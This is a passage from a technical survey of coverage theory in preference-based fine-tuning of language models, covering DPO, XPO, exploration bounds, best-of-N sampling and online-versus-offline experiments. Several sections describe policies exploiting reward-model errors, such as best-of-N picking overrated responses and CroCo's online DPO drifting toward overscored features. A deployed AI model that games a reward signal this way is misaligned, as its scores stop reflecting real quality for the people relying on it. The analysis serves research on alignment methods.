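In Kim and colleagues' comparison, ε is the distance between the learned and target parameters. Apart from logarithms, on-policy DPO needs about

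R²/ε² + C(R)·log(R/ε)

labels in total. They prove that any offline learner restricted to pairs from π_ref needs at least about C(R)/ε² in the worst case. Earlier lower bounds covered only the initial price of coverage, not how the error falls after that. In the hard problem described in the first section, the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least of order C/n once n is large enough, so halving it takes twice as many labels.

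Kim and colleagues call the difference an exponential separation because C multiplies log(R/ε) in the on-policy formula and 1/ε² in the other. The number of labels still grows as 1/ε² for both methods, and on-policy training can reduce it by a factor of at most about C(R)/R². The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of d, so the comparison is clearest when the coverage coefficient is much larger than d, the number of features.

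The formula for on-policy DPO has the same structure as Zhao and colleagues' two-stage bound. A parameter error of ε causes a loss of at most δ = βε² on the penalised objective. With β = 1/R, the term R²/ε² equals 1/(βδ), which is the size of the second batch in the two-stage method.

Equal batches waste samples because the batch size needed to shrink the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which varies with r. If C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is 881 at r = 5, 7.4 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and late ones because the estimate must be precise, but those in between can be small. Kim and colleagues prove that if C(r) grows faster than r², a schedule of shrinking batches followed by one large final batch reduces the total to about the sum of the first and last batches. The number of rounds is then about log R, regardless of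 ε.

### Designing the comparisons in advance

The cost of coverage depends on which responses people label first, and a designer could choose something better than responses from π_ref. Kim and colleagues construct a distribution π_g, which they call a preferential G-optimal design, in three steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest value of the centred formula φᵀΣ⁻¹φ from the second section. The minimum is d.
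2. Measure all features from their averages under these distributions, and find the best joint distribution over prompts and responses for the centred features.
3. Take from the joint distribution only how often it uses each prompt, and draw the responses to that prompt from the distribution in step 1.

With comparisons drawn this way, the largest value of the centred formula over all prompts and responses is at most d², however badly π_ref covers the target. For 20 features, the bound is 400. It is not known whether a better choice of prompts could bring the bound closer to d.

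The training algorithm then runs two rounds of DPO, drawing half of the data in each from π_g and half from the current policy. Because π_g never changes, the designer can generate its half of the data before training starts. This half ensures that the first round produces a policy with good coverage, and new responses from that policy make the second round's estimate precise. About dR²/ε² labels are enough, a bound that contains neither C nor λ. Here ε is the parameter error weighted by how much each feature varies under π*, and it must be at most of order 1/d.

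The construction is infeasible for a language model because it requires a fixed list of features and a search over every response to every prompt. It might also select strange text that people would find hard to compare, because a design selects responses for unusual features without regard to quality.

Liu derives a related rule for multi-step problems where the learner can request a sample for any action in any state. For a large budget, the best plan is to sample each state-action pair in proportion to the square root of its contribution to the final loss. Sampling all pairs equally often can increase the loss by a factor as large as the number of pairs, if a few noisy pairs matter most.

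### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues tested plain on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two summaries per post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one. The on-policy run repeated this for five rounds, while the offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five repetitions, on-policy training improved both the reward score and the win rate against the initial model, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The offline run levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

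The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. Besides DPO, it included methods that learn from the reward model's scores instead of binary labels. One such method, *REBEL*, starts each round from the previous policy. Kim and colleagues point out that with perfect optimisation, every round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) again. Running K rounds therefore has the same effect as dividing β by K, and the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response.

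They propose two remedies. The first, preference distillation, converts the scores into preference probabilities and always measures the policy's change relative to π_ref. The second, reward calibration, keeps the previous policy as the baseline but subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned. In theory, learning from scores also removes the random noise in preference labels, so the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. But it cannot fall below the reward model's own error, which more samples from the policy do not reduce.

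The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the initial model scored 32.0%. The offline runs made three passes over the data for DPO and preference distillation, and five for REBEL.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | not run |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | not run |
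| *REBEL* | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Reward calibration | not reported | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

DPO gained 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points in successive rounds. The shrinking gains are consistent with fast convergence, but they could have many other causes, and the experiments did not measure coverage. *REBEL* declined after its third round, as predicted, but by less than one point on a test with 805 prompts, where sampling error alone can be larger. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little between the offline and on-policy versions of DPO.

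These comparisons also do not test the claim about sample complexity. In the summary experiment, both runs made the same number of passes, but the on-policy run used five times as many labels because it received new ones in every round. A direct test would give the offline run the same number of labels, all on responses from the initial model.

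## Exploration: which coverage costs online learning can avoid

The two-stage method of the previous section takes its first batch from π_ref, so it needs more labels in at least that batch when π_ref has poor coverage. A learner that chooses its own samples might avoid needing these extra labels by deliberately trying responses that π_ref almost never gives, which theorists call active exploration. In passive exploration, the learner samples from its current policy and relies on chance to produce something new. Active exploration can make the number of labels independent of coverage, but in the worst case poor coverage still increases the computation required.

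### Coverability

Concentrability describes one particular source of data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, defined coverability as the best concentrability that any source could achieve, even one that nobody knows how to produce. For a single prompt and a class of policies Π,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π in Π and y of π(y)/μ(y),

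where μ can be any distribution over responses. They also prove a simpler formula:

C_cov = Σ over y of (max over π in Π of π(y)).

If the largest ratio for some μ is C, then max π(y) is at most C·μ(y) for every response. Because μ sums to 1, the sum of max π(y) over responses is at most C. Choosing μ proportional to max π(y) makes C equal to this sum. With several prompts, C_cov is the sum over responses, averaged over prompts.

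Suppose there are a million responses and the class contains only π_ref, a policy that always gives A, and a policy that always gives B. If π_ref gives A and B with probability one in a million each, C_glo is a million. But C_cov is about 3, because A and B each contribute 1 to the sum and the other responses together contribute almost 1. A dataset that took a third of its responses from each policy would cover all three policies with ratios of at most 3.

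If the class contained every possible policy, C_cov would equal the number of responses. Like a density ratio, it does not account for generalisation. For example, suppose K responses have two-dimensional feature vectors spaced evenly around a circle. If β is small enough that each response has a policy that singles it out, C_cov is about K, even though two weights determine the whole reward function.

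A learner can benefit from a good distribution without knowing it. Xie and colleagues prove this for an existing algorithm called GOLF, which keeps every value function that fits the data so far and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Either the prediction is right and the reward is high, or it is wrong and the new data help to correct it. This principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, is the opposite of the pessimism that helps with fixed data. With H steps and N candidate value functions, the total loss over T attempts is at most of order

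H·√(C_cov·T·log N),

leaving out other logarithms.

The proof uses the unknown distribution μ only as a benchmark for visit counts. It treats a state-action pair as new until the learner's past policies have together visited it about C_cov·μ times in expectation. Since μ sums to one, expected visits to new pairs total at most 2C_cov. Once a pair is no longer new, the learner's own data cover it well enough for a change of measure.

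The theorem also assumes that looking one step ahead with any value function in the class gives another function in the class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that small coverability alone is not enough in problems with many steps, even if the learner can request samples from any state and action. In that setting, a polynomial guarantee is possible if the learner also has a class of value functions that contains the correct one.

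Some coverage conditions that suffice offline do not help online. Pessimistic methods only need data that cover the best policy, and such data exist in every problem because running the best policy would generate them. An online version of single-policy coverage would therefore equal 1 for every problem, easy or hard.

Xie and colleagues also consider a condition that, like feature-based coverage, restricts only the errors that the candidate value functions can make. They construct problems with two actions per step where this condition's coefficient is at most C, but every online learner needs a number of attempts that is exponential in C, exponential in H or proportional to the number of states, whichever is smallest. This lower bound is trivial when there is only one step, so it does not rule out feature-based guarantees that treat a whole response as a single step.

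### A good response that π_ref gives once in 10,000 times

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) shows that passive exploration can fail with only two responses. In its example, one response has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of ½. If π_ref gives the better response with probability 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.01, the best policy for the penalised objective gives that response practically every time, so C* is 10,000. π_ref scores 0.41 lower than the best policy on that objective.

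Online DPO starts by drawing two responses from π_ref. There is a 99.98% chance that both are the bad one, in which case the label is uninformative and training leaves the policy at π_ref. The next round then has the same odds. Each round uses one label, and the good response takes 5,000 rounds to appear on average, with a 37% chance that it does not appear in the first 5,000.

Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.18, there is a π_ref with which online DPO can still be at least 1/8 short of optimal after ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but fewer than two at β = 0.1, so the result matters only when the penalty is weak. Online DPO can also fail for K/2 rounds with any π_ref over K responses, where K is between 4 and e^(1/(8β)), if the least likely response is the only good one. On-policy DPO therefore does not, in general, remove the need for the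 initial policy to cover good responses.

### Optimism in the loss or in the reward

Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to online DPO. In each round, a rater compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from π_ref. The learner then finds the policy that minimises

DPO loss + α·Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where both parts include all rounds so far and α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism.

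The new term encourages optimism by lowering the probability of responses drawn from π_ref. A DPO policy and its implied reward r are linked by β log(π/π_ref) = r − β log Z. Comparisons do not determine the level of r, so we can set its average under π_ref to zero. The average of β log π(ỹ) over responses ỹ from π_ref is then a constant minus β log Z, where β log Z is the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore selects the one whose implied reward implies the greatest possible improvement over π_ref. The pessimistic method that adds a supervised loss to DPO uses the same term with the opposite sign.

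In the two-response case, suppose the class contains only π_ref and the optimal policy π*. After a first round with two bad responses, both policies fit the data equally well. But log π(ỹ) is almost 0 for π_ref and about −41 for π*, so XPO switches to π*. The second round then compares the good response with the bad one.

For a class of N policies, Xie and colleagues bound XPO's loss on the penalised objective by a quantity of order

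(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·log N / T),

leaving out other logarithms. R is the range of the rewards, and V limits the size of β log(π/π_ref) for every policy in the class, which must contain π*. The number of labels grows as C_cov/ε², however badly π_ref covers π*. Since the bound has no factor of e^(1/β), β can shrink as the data grow, which gives a guarantee for reward alone. A more general version replaces C_cov with a coefficient that accounts for generalisation and gives polynomial bounds for linear problems.

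A more direct form of optimism raises the estimated reward. KL-UCB, the algorithm for one-step problems in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, fits a reward function to all the ratings so far, adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward in proportion to the uncertainty of that estimate, and samples from the best policy for the raised rewards. KL-PCB, the pessimistic method for fixed data, subtracts a similar amount from the estimated reward.

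The proof is almost a mirror image too. With high probability, the raised reward is at least as high as the true one for every response. The path from π* to the learner's policy π_t then adds probability to the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error is highest at the end of the path. The loss is therefore at most

(1/β)·E_πt[(raised reward − r*)²].

The average here is over π_t, the policy that generates the next sample, so the learner collects data where its errors matter. For KL-PCB, the average was over π*, which a fixed dataset may cover poorly.

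KL-UCB's total loss over T rounds is of order d·log(N·T)/β, where N is now the number of candidate rewards and d is the eluder dimension from the bound for online greedy sampling. Reaching an average loss of ε takes about d·log N/(βε) ratings, with no coverage coefficient. The bound for the greedy learner of Wang and colleagues contains neither d nor a coverage coefficient, but it does contain e^(2/β). Suppose d = 20, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and π_ref covers one feature so poorly that D² = 10,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, KL-UCB needs 20,000 ratings, while the two-stage method needs about a million.

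This advantage depends on generalisation. For K unrelated responses, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that the total loss grows at least as fast as K·log T/β in the worst case, and that a variant of KL-UCB matches this bound to within a factor of about log T. When the penalty is weak, the total loss grows as √(K·T), up to logarithmic factors. With 10^470 possible responses and no shared features, no exploration strategy would help.

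### Labels and computation

XPO solved the two-response case quickly because its policy class was a list that included the right policy. A developer has no such list for a language model, and a rater can recognise a good response only after someone or something has generated it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore count the number of ratings separately from the number of times the learner samples a response from a model.

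They study policies of the form π_ref·exp(θᵀφ/β)/Z, where φ contains d features. The learner sees a response and its features only when a model generates it. With rewards on a scale of about 1, they prove that any learner must either obtain ratings for at least an eighth as many responses as exist or make at least about

min(C*, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

calls to a model. This holds even if the learner can sample from every policy in the class.

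In the hard problem, one hidden response has a high reward, and π_ref almost never gives it. A policy with different weights θ is just as unlikely to give it unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search over directions, which takes time exponential in d, or draw about C* responses from π_ref. For C* = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the first term is the smallest if there are at least 7,400 features. At β = 0.1, the second term caps the bound at about 148 calls, so this theorem too matters mainly for weak penalties.

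Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of ratings from growing with C*. It draws many pairs of responses from π_ref but requests a rating only when the difference between a pair's features is new, as measured by a formula like the φᵀΣ⁻¹φ of feature-based coverage. Only a limited number of pairs can be new in this sense, however many it draws. It then alternates between fitting a reward and sampling from an improved policy, ignoring the estimated reward difference wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty. It samples from the improved policy by drawing responses from π_ref and rejecting most of them, which takes about C* draws per accepted response.

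In the case with π_ref(good) = 10⁻⁴, the learner must still draw 10,000 responses on average to see the good one, but it does not need ratings for thousands of copies of the bad one. Raters prefer the good response 62% of the time, so a majority of 45 comparisons between the two has a 95% chance of favouring it. Online DPO would have used about 5,000 labels to find the good response in the first place.

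With rewards between 0 and 1, the general guarantee requires about d²/(β·min(ε, β)) ratings. The number of calls is about C*/β² times the square of the number of ratings. For d = 20, β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and C* = 10,000, that is 400,000 ratings and more than 10^17 calls, before constants and logarithms. The result therefore separates the number of ratings from the number of calls in principle, but it requires too many calls to be practical. Using the trained system also takes a lot of computation, because every answer can require about C* draws from π_ref.

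Foster and colleagues prove that a better training loss cannot, in general, avoid the computationally demanding sampling if the method explores only with policies of the form above. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, such a method cannot be efficient in both ratings and running time, even if the time may grow with e^(1/β). They turn a logic formula into a training problem in which almost every policy gives a useless response, except those whose weights encode an assignment that satisfies much of the formula. XPO is such a method. Its number of labels does not depend on π_ref's coverage, but its optimism term makes the loss non-convex, and finding the minimum can be intractable. KL-UCB is not efficient in this framework either.

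A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues can reduce computation by returning to a promising partial response and continuing from there. Its running time depends on the largest ratio for a single token, not on the product over the whole response. This result requires the optimal policy to have the linear form at every token, which does not follow from linear rewards. Foster and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

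### Near-certain preferences

XPO's bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which becomes e^(4R) in the number of labels required. This factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model rather than from coverage, because under that model a large reward gap makes the rater's choice almost certain.

For example, suppose two responses have rewards of 9 and 10, and an opponent has a reward of 0. The two responses beat the opponent 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. Using these win rates to tell which response is better with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 comparisons of each response with the opponent, even if all three responses were common in the data. A direct comparison between the two favours the better one 73% of the time, so the majority of 11 such comparisons would be right with about the same confidence.

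Xie and colleagues called the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an online learner can avoid it by choosing better opponents. XPO always compares the current policy with π_ref, which loses nearly every time once the policy has improved. The paper's method, SE-POPO, trains in about R stages and uses the policy from each stage as the opponent in the next. Its optimism bonus favors a high predicted win rate against the opponent rather than a high reward.

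If the opponent is weak, a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would must be better than it by at least a constant amount of reward. After about R stages, the opponent is therefore good enough for win rates to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The total number of labels is of order

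d·R⁷·log N/ε²,

where ε concerns reward without the KL penalty and d is the number of features that determine the preference probabilities. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^(4R) is about 2 × 10^17.

The guarantee assumes that KL(π*‖π_ref) is bounded and that β shrinks as the data grow. If π* always gives a response that π_ref gives with probability 1 in 10,000, this divergence is only 9.2, so the guarantee depends on the logarithm of coverage. As with XPO, the theorem is stated in terms of the number of labels and assumes exact optimisation.

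*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also proves that some earlier optimistic methods choose their comparisons inefficiently. It proposes sampling where uncertainty about reward differences matters most for improving the policy. Without prompts, this method's total loss grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, and depends only polynomially on the other parameters.

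Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with online DPO and XPO over three rounds, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model to label preferences. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for SE-POPO. Exploration made little difference on held-out prompts similar to the training prompts, where the win rates were 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3% with the same reward model as judge. The two exploratory methods, XPO and SE-POPO, also produced slightly longer answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the exploration bonus, which they used in a simplified form that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses.

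A separate test supports their account of weak opponents more directly. They ran online DPO once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of the two from π_ref. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 in the first version and from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. The published table appears to swap the two third-round values, judging by the main results. Win rates against the initial model differed by less than two percentage points because both versions already beat it about 90% of the time.

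## Whether coverage explains the gap between online and offline methods in practice

In most controlled comparisons, policies trained on fresh responses beat policies trained on a fixed dataset, even when both methods start from the same human labels. Coverage theory offers a natural explanation. In Song and colleagues' theorem separating DPO from RLHF, however, fresh responses only let the learner measure the KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* goes beyond the theorem when it uses this separation to explain why PPO does better than DPO on preference data that are not diverse. It attributes PPO's advantage to exploration, which lets online methods find good responses that the dataset lacks.

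Coverage could therefore matter in two ways. Online training might work better because it uses a wider range of responses, or because fresh responses let the learner penalise drift from π_ref.

### Replaying online data offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether a wider range of responses is enough to explain the gap. For each of four public datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations), they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used it in place of human raters to relabel the data. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method used the same labels to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then judged pairs of responses generated by the current policy. Both methods minimised the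 IPO loss.

The online runs used a single setting, with 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each. The offline runs used several learning rates and values of β, and lasted up to 20,000 steps. Online policies still reached higher peak win rates on all four datasets, and they generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Excessive drift from the starting policy therefore cannot fully explain the gap. However, two policies with the same KL divergence can have moved towards quite different responses.

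To isolate the effect of the data, Tang and colleagues saved all of the about 128,000 pairs from the online run. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs, which leaves coverage unchanged, and trained on them offline. The resulting policies were little better than those trained on the original dataset, except on the chatbot conversations, where they came close to online performance. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence.

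Tang and colleagues conclude that data coverage alone cannot explain the gap. This is consistent with the result of Song and colleagues, whose guarantee for offline methods requires the data to cover every policy, not just those visited in one online run. A learner trained on the shuffled data can still drift towards responses that none of the visited policies produced.

A second experiment tested data quality. Both responses in each pair now came from the final online policy, and the large preference model labelled them again. After 20,000 steps, the offline policy was only slightly better than the starting policy. Tang and colleagues count this as evidence against data quality as the explanation, but it also looks like a failure of coverage. Comparing two excellent responses shows which is better, but not that both are better than what the starting policy usually produces. The researchers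 suspect that the theory broke down because the final online policy covers only a small part of the response space.

Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from the step-800 policy gave better results than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The results were not clearly better than those from the original dataset, whose responses already resembled the starting policy's.

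Coverage explained more of the gap in other conditions. When both methods imitated the winning response in each pair, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training. With the IPO loss, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data narrowed on two of three datasets as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. Coverage may therefore matter more in larger models than the main result suggests.

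### Later comparisons

Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both methods. The online version sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting policy and formed a new pair from the best and worst, as ranked by a reward model fitted to the human labels. This raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, whatever fraction of the human labels they used.

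The comparison changed the source of the summaries as well as the labels. The original human comparisons involved summaries from many models, while the new pairs all came from π_ref. Swamy and colleagues also built an offline dataset entirely from π_ref's summaries, with GPT-4o as the rater. With this dataset, online training from the same starting policy only matched offline training, as a coverage explanation would predict. But online training that started from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy, without new labels from the rater. Poor coverage of π_ref is a less likely cause of that gain, since the labelled data came from π_ref.

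Swamy and colleagues accept that offline methods' weak control of the KL divergence contributes to the gap, but they doubt that this explains all of it. HyPO adds the missing KL penalty without fully closing the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for leaving π_ref, performs well on several benchmarks.

Online training can also do worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of cross-lingual training on a model's own responses, offline DPO peaked at about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO with the same external reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps moving towards features that the reward model scores too highly.

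### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation that does not depend on coverage. Recognising a good summary may require a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks may need less data to learn simpler functions. If so, a set of labels that is too small to train a good policy directly can still be large enough to train a good reward model. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

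Shi and colleagues show where the extra complexity comes from. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. The best policy multiplies π_ref's probability for the next token by exp(q/β), up to a normalising constant, where

q = β log E_ref[exp(r*/β)]

and the average is over all the ways π_ref might finish the response after that token. Even if r* is simple, q can be complicated, because it also depends on everything that π_ref might write next.

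This complexity explains reward learning's advantage over DPO when only k of d features matter. Reward learning has a guarantee of order k·log(d)/n under stronger conditions, but only √(k·log(d)/n) without them. Ignoring constants, the weaker guarantee is better than DPO's d/n only when n, the number of comparisons, is below d²/(k·log d), or about 29,000 if 5 of 1,000 features matter.

Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when one of the models is too weak. They trained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, using a known reward function as the ground truth. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model. Both methods used fresh responses, so a lack of them cannot explain these differences.

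Their theory includes problems where the policy class is too small and online DPO still performs worse than RLHF. But if the reward and policy classes are equally limited, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO, even with unlimited data. A gain from fresh samples therefore does not prove that coverage was poor.

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. In one task, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point. Another task used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures overlap with a single human-written summary, so a model would have to know the text it needed to write in order to judge well. Online training did not improve the score on this task, although another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

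Neither test clearly separates the explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap between online and offline methods. The ROUGE-L test is better because it leaves the set of possible responses unchanged. But a reward model that cannot predict the human summary will be inaccurate, and online training would then help little under any explanation.

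A more decisive experiment would fix the reward, both networks and the number of labels, and vary only the policy that generates the labelled pairs. If coverage causes the gap, the gap should shrink as the pairs include more of the responses that offline training drifts towards. If the gap exists because judging responses is easier than writing them, it should remain even with good coverage until there are enough labels to determine the policy directly. If the policy class is too small, the gap should persist even with unlimited labels but close with a larger policy.

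### Why the coefficients are hard to measure

Such an experiment would need a measure of coverage, and the theoretical coefficients are hard to measure in a real language model. The target policy π* depends on the true reward, which is unknown. A researcher can use the trained policy instead and compute its ratio to π_ref for any one response, but summarising these ratios across all responses is difficult.

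The KL divergence is the easiest summary to estimate because it averages logarithms. Tang and colleagues estimated it from one response to each of 256 prompts. The average ratio is much harder to estimate. Suppose the log-ratio is normally distributed over the trained policy's responses, with a mean of 27, about the KL divergence that PPO reached in *REBEL*. The variance must then be 54, because the average of π_ref/π under π equals one when the two policies can produce the same responses. The average ratio is therefore e^54, or about 3 × 10²³. Half of this average comes from responses more than 7.3 standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in 10¹³ samples. An estimate from 1,000 samples would typically be too low by a factor of tens of thousands.

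The maximum is even harder to estimate, because it may occur at a response that ordinary sampling would never produce, like the sequence Kwa and colleagues had to search for.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. The chance of drawing a particular response at least once is at most N·π_ref(y|x), so the density ratio of the best-of-N policy to π_ref is at most N.

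Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much true reward this method loses compared with a target policy π*. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of order

C*/N + √N·γ,

leaving out logarithms. Here C* is the average density ratio of π*, and γ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from π_ref. More draws make it likelier that one of them is as good as a response from π*, which reduces the first term. They also increase the chance of drawing a response that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second. With C* = 10 and γ = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

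Best-of-N's worst-case loss falls only as γ^(2/3), even with the best choice of N. Huang and colleagues' alternative applies the χ² penalty from χPO by accepting or rejecting draws from π_ref. Its loss is of order √C*·γ, about 0.03 in the example, and no method can have a better worst-case rate.

They also tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a public reward model. The accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, although the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic method avoided this decline.

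A best-of-N curve therefore reflects both coverage and errors in the reward model. If an exact checker replaces the reward model, γ is zero and only the part that depends on coverage remains.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that suits this case. The coverage profile of a model π̂ for a policy π is

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = P(π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N),

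where the responses come from π. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage, since Cov_N is the share of π's responses that are at least N times less likely under π̂. Chen and colleagues show that with an exact checker and about N draws from π̂, best-of-N falls short of π by about Cov_N in the worst case.

Unlike the KL divergence, the profile does not depend on how extreme the largest ratios are. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 1% in the training distribution. There is a 61% chance that 50 training examples do not include it, in which case a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The KL divergence from the training distribution to the model is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.01 for any N above 1.

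This also makes the profile easier to estimate when both models are known. In the example with normally distributed log-ratios, 1,000 responses would be enough to show that about half have ratios above e^27, or 5 × 10¹¹. The KL divergence gives only a loose bound, Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e). With a KL divergence of 27, this bound guarantees that Cov_N is at most 10% only when N is at least about 10^118.

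Chen and colleagues tested the coverage profile on a graph-reasoning task. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on it. During training, the KL divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, and for large N the profile predicted best-of-N success better. Neither measure can be computed directly for ordinary pre-training data, because the distribution that produced the data is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing between checkpoints with tournaments based on quantities developers can estimate.

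The profile cannot replace the coefficients in the bounds for preference learning, because it counts the responses with extreme ratios but does not limit how much a reward model's errors on those responses can grow.

### Coverage as the share of problems solved

Research on mathematical reasoning often uses "coverage" to mean the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, or pass@k. This has a direct connection to density ratios when every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose that π_ref solves a problem with probability p, and that correct responses have a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0. The formula for π* then gives every correct response the same ratio,

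π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = e^(1/β)/(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)),

which is at most 1/p. If π_ref solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, C* for that problem is at most 1,000. Repeated attempts can therefore give an estimated limit on C* without computing any density ratios. For a whole set of problems, the hardest one determines this limit, and if π_ref never solves it, the attempts only show that p is probably small.

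Pass@k after training instead measures how often the trained policy itself finds correct answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the single-attempt success rate rose but the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, both increased, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% for 1,024.

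A fall in pass@1024 means that training made correct answers rarer on some problems, so the trained policy would be a worse source of data for them. A fall does not show that any response has a large ratio π/π_ref, and a rise does not show that the model can now produce responses that were previously impossible. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the frequencies of existing strategies can move pass@k in either direction. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimisation as mainly reshaping existing behaviour.

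Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's responses used an approach that was missing from 16 responses by the original model. But an approach that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 responses.

A model can also have very large density ratios while its success rate changes only modestly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They also tested a hybrid that sampled from the original model but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The hybrid solved 18.4% of problems in a single attempt and 67.5%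 in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% in 256 attempts for the trained model.

These figures imply a lower limit on the hybrid's density ratios. The original model gives each borrowed token a probability of at most ½, because it prefers another token, whereas the hybrid always chooses the borrowed one. An average response has 6,217 tokens, about 249 of them borrowed. The hybrid is therefore at least 2^249, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely to produce such a response as the original model with the same sampling settings. Yet its average chance of answering a problem correctly is less than twice the original model's. The density ratio is so large because each wording of the same correct answer counts separately.
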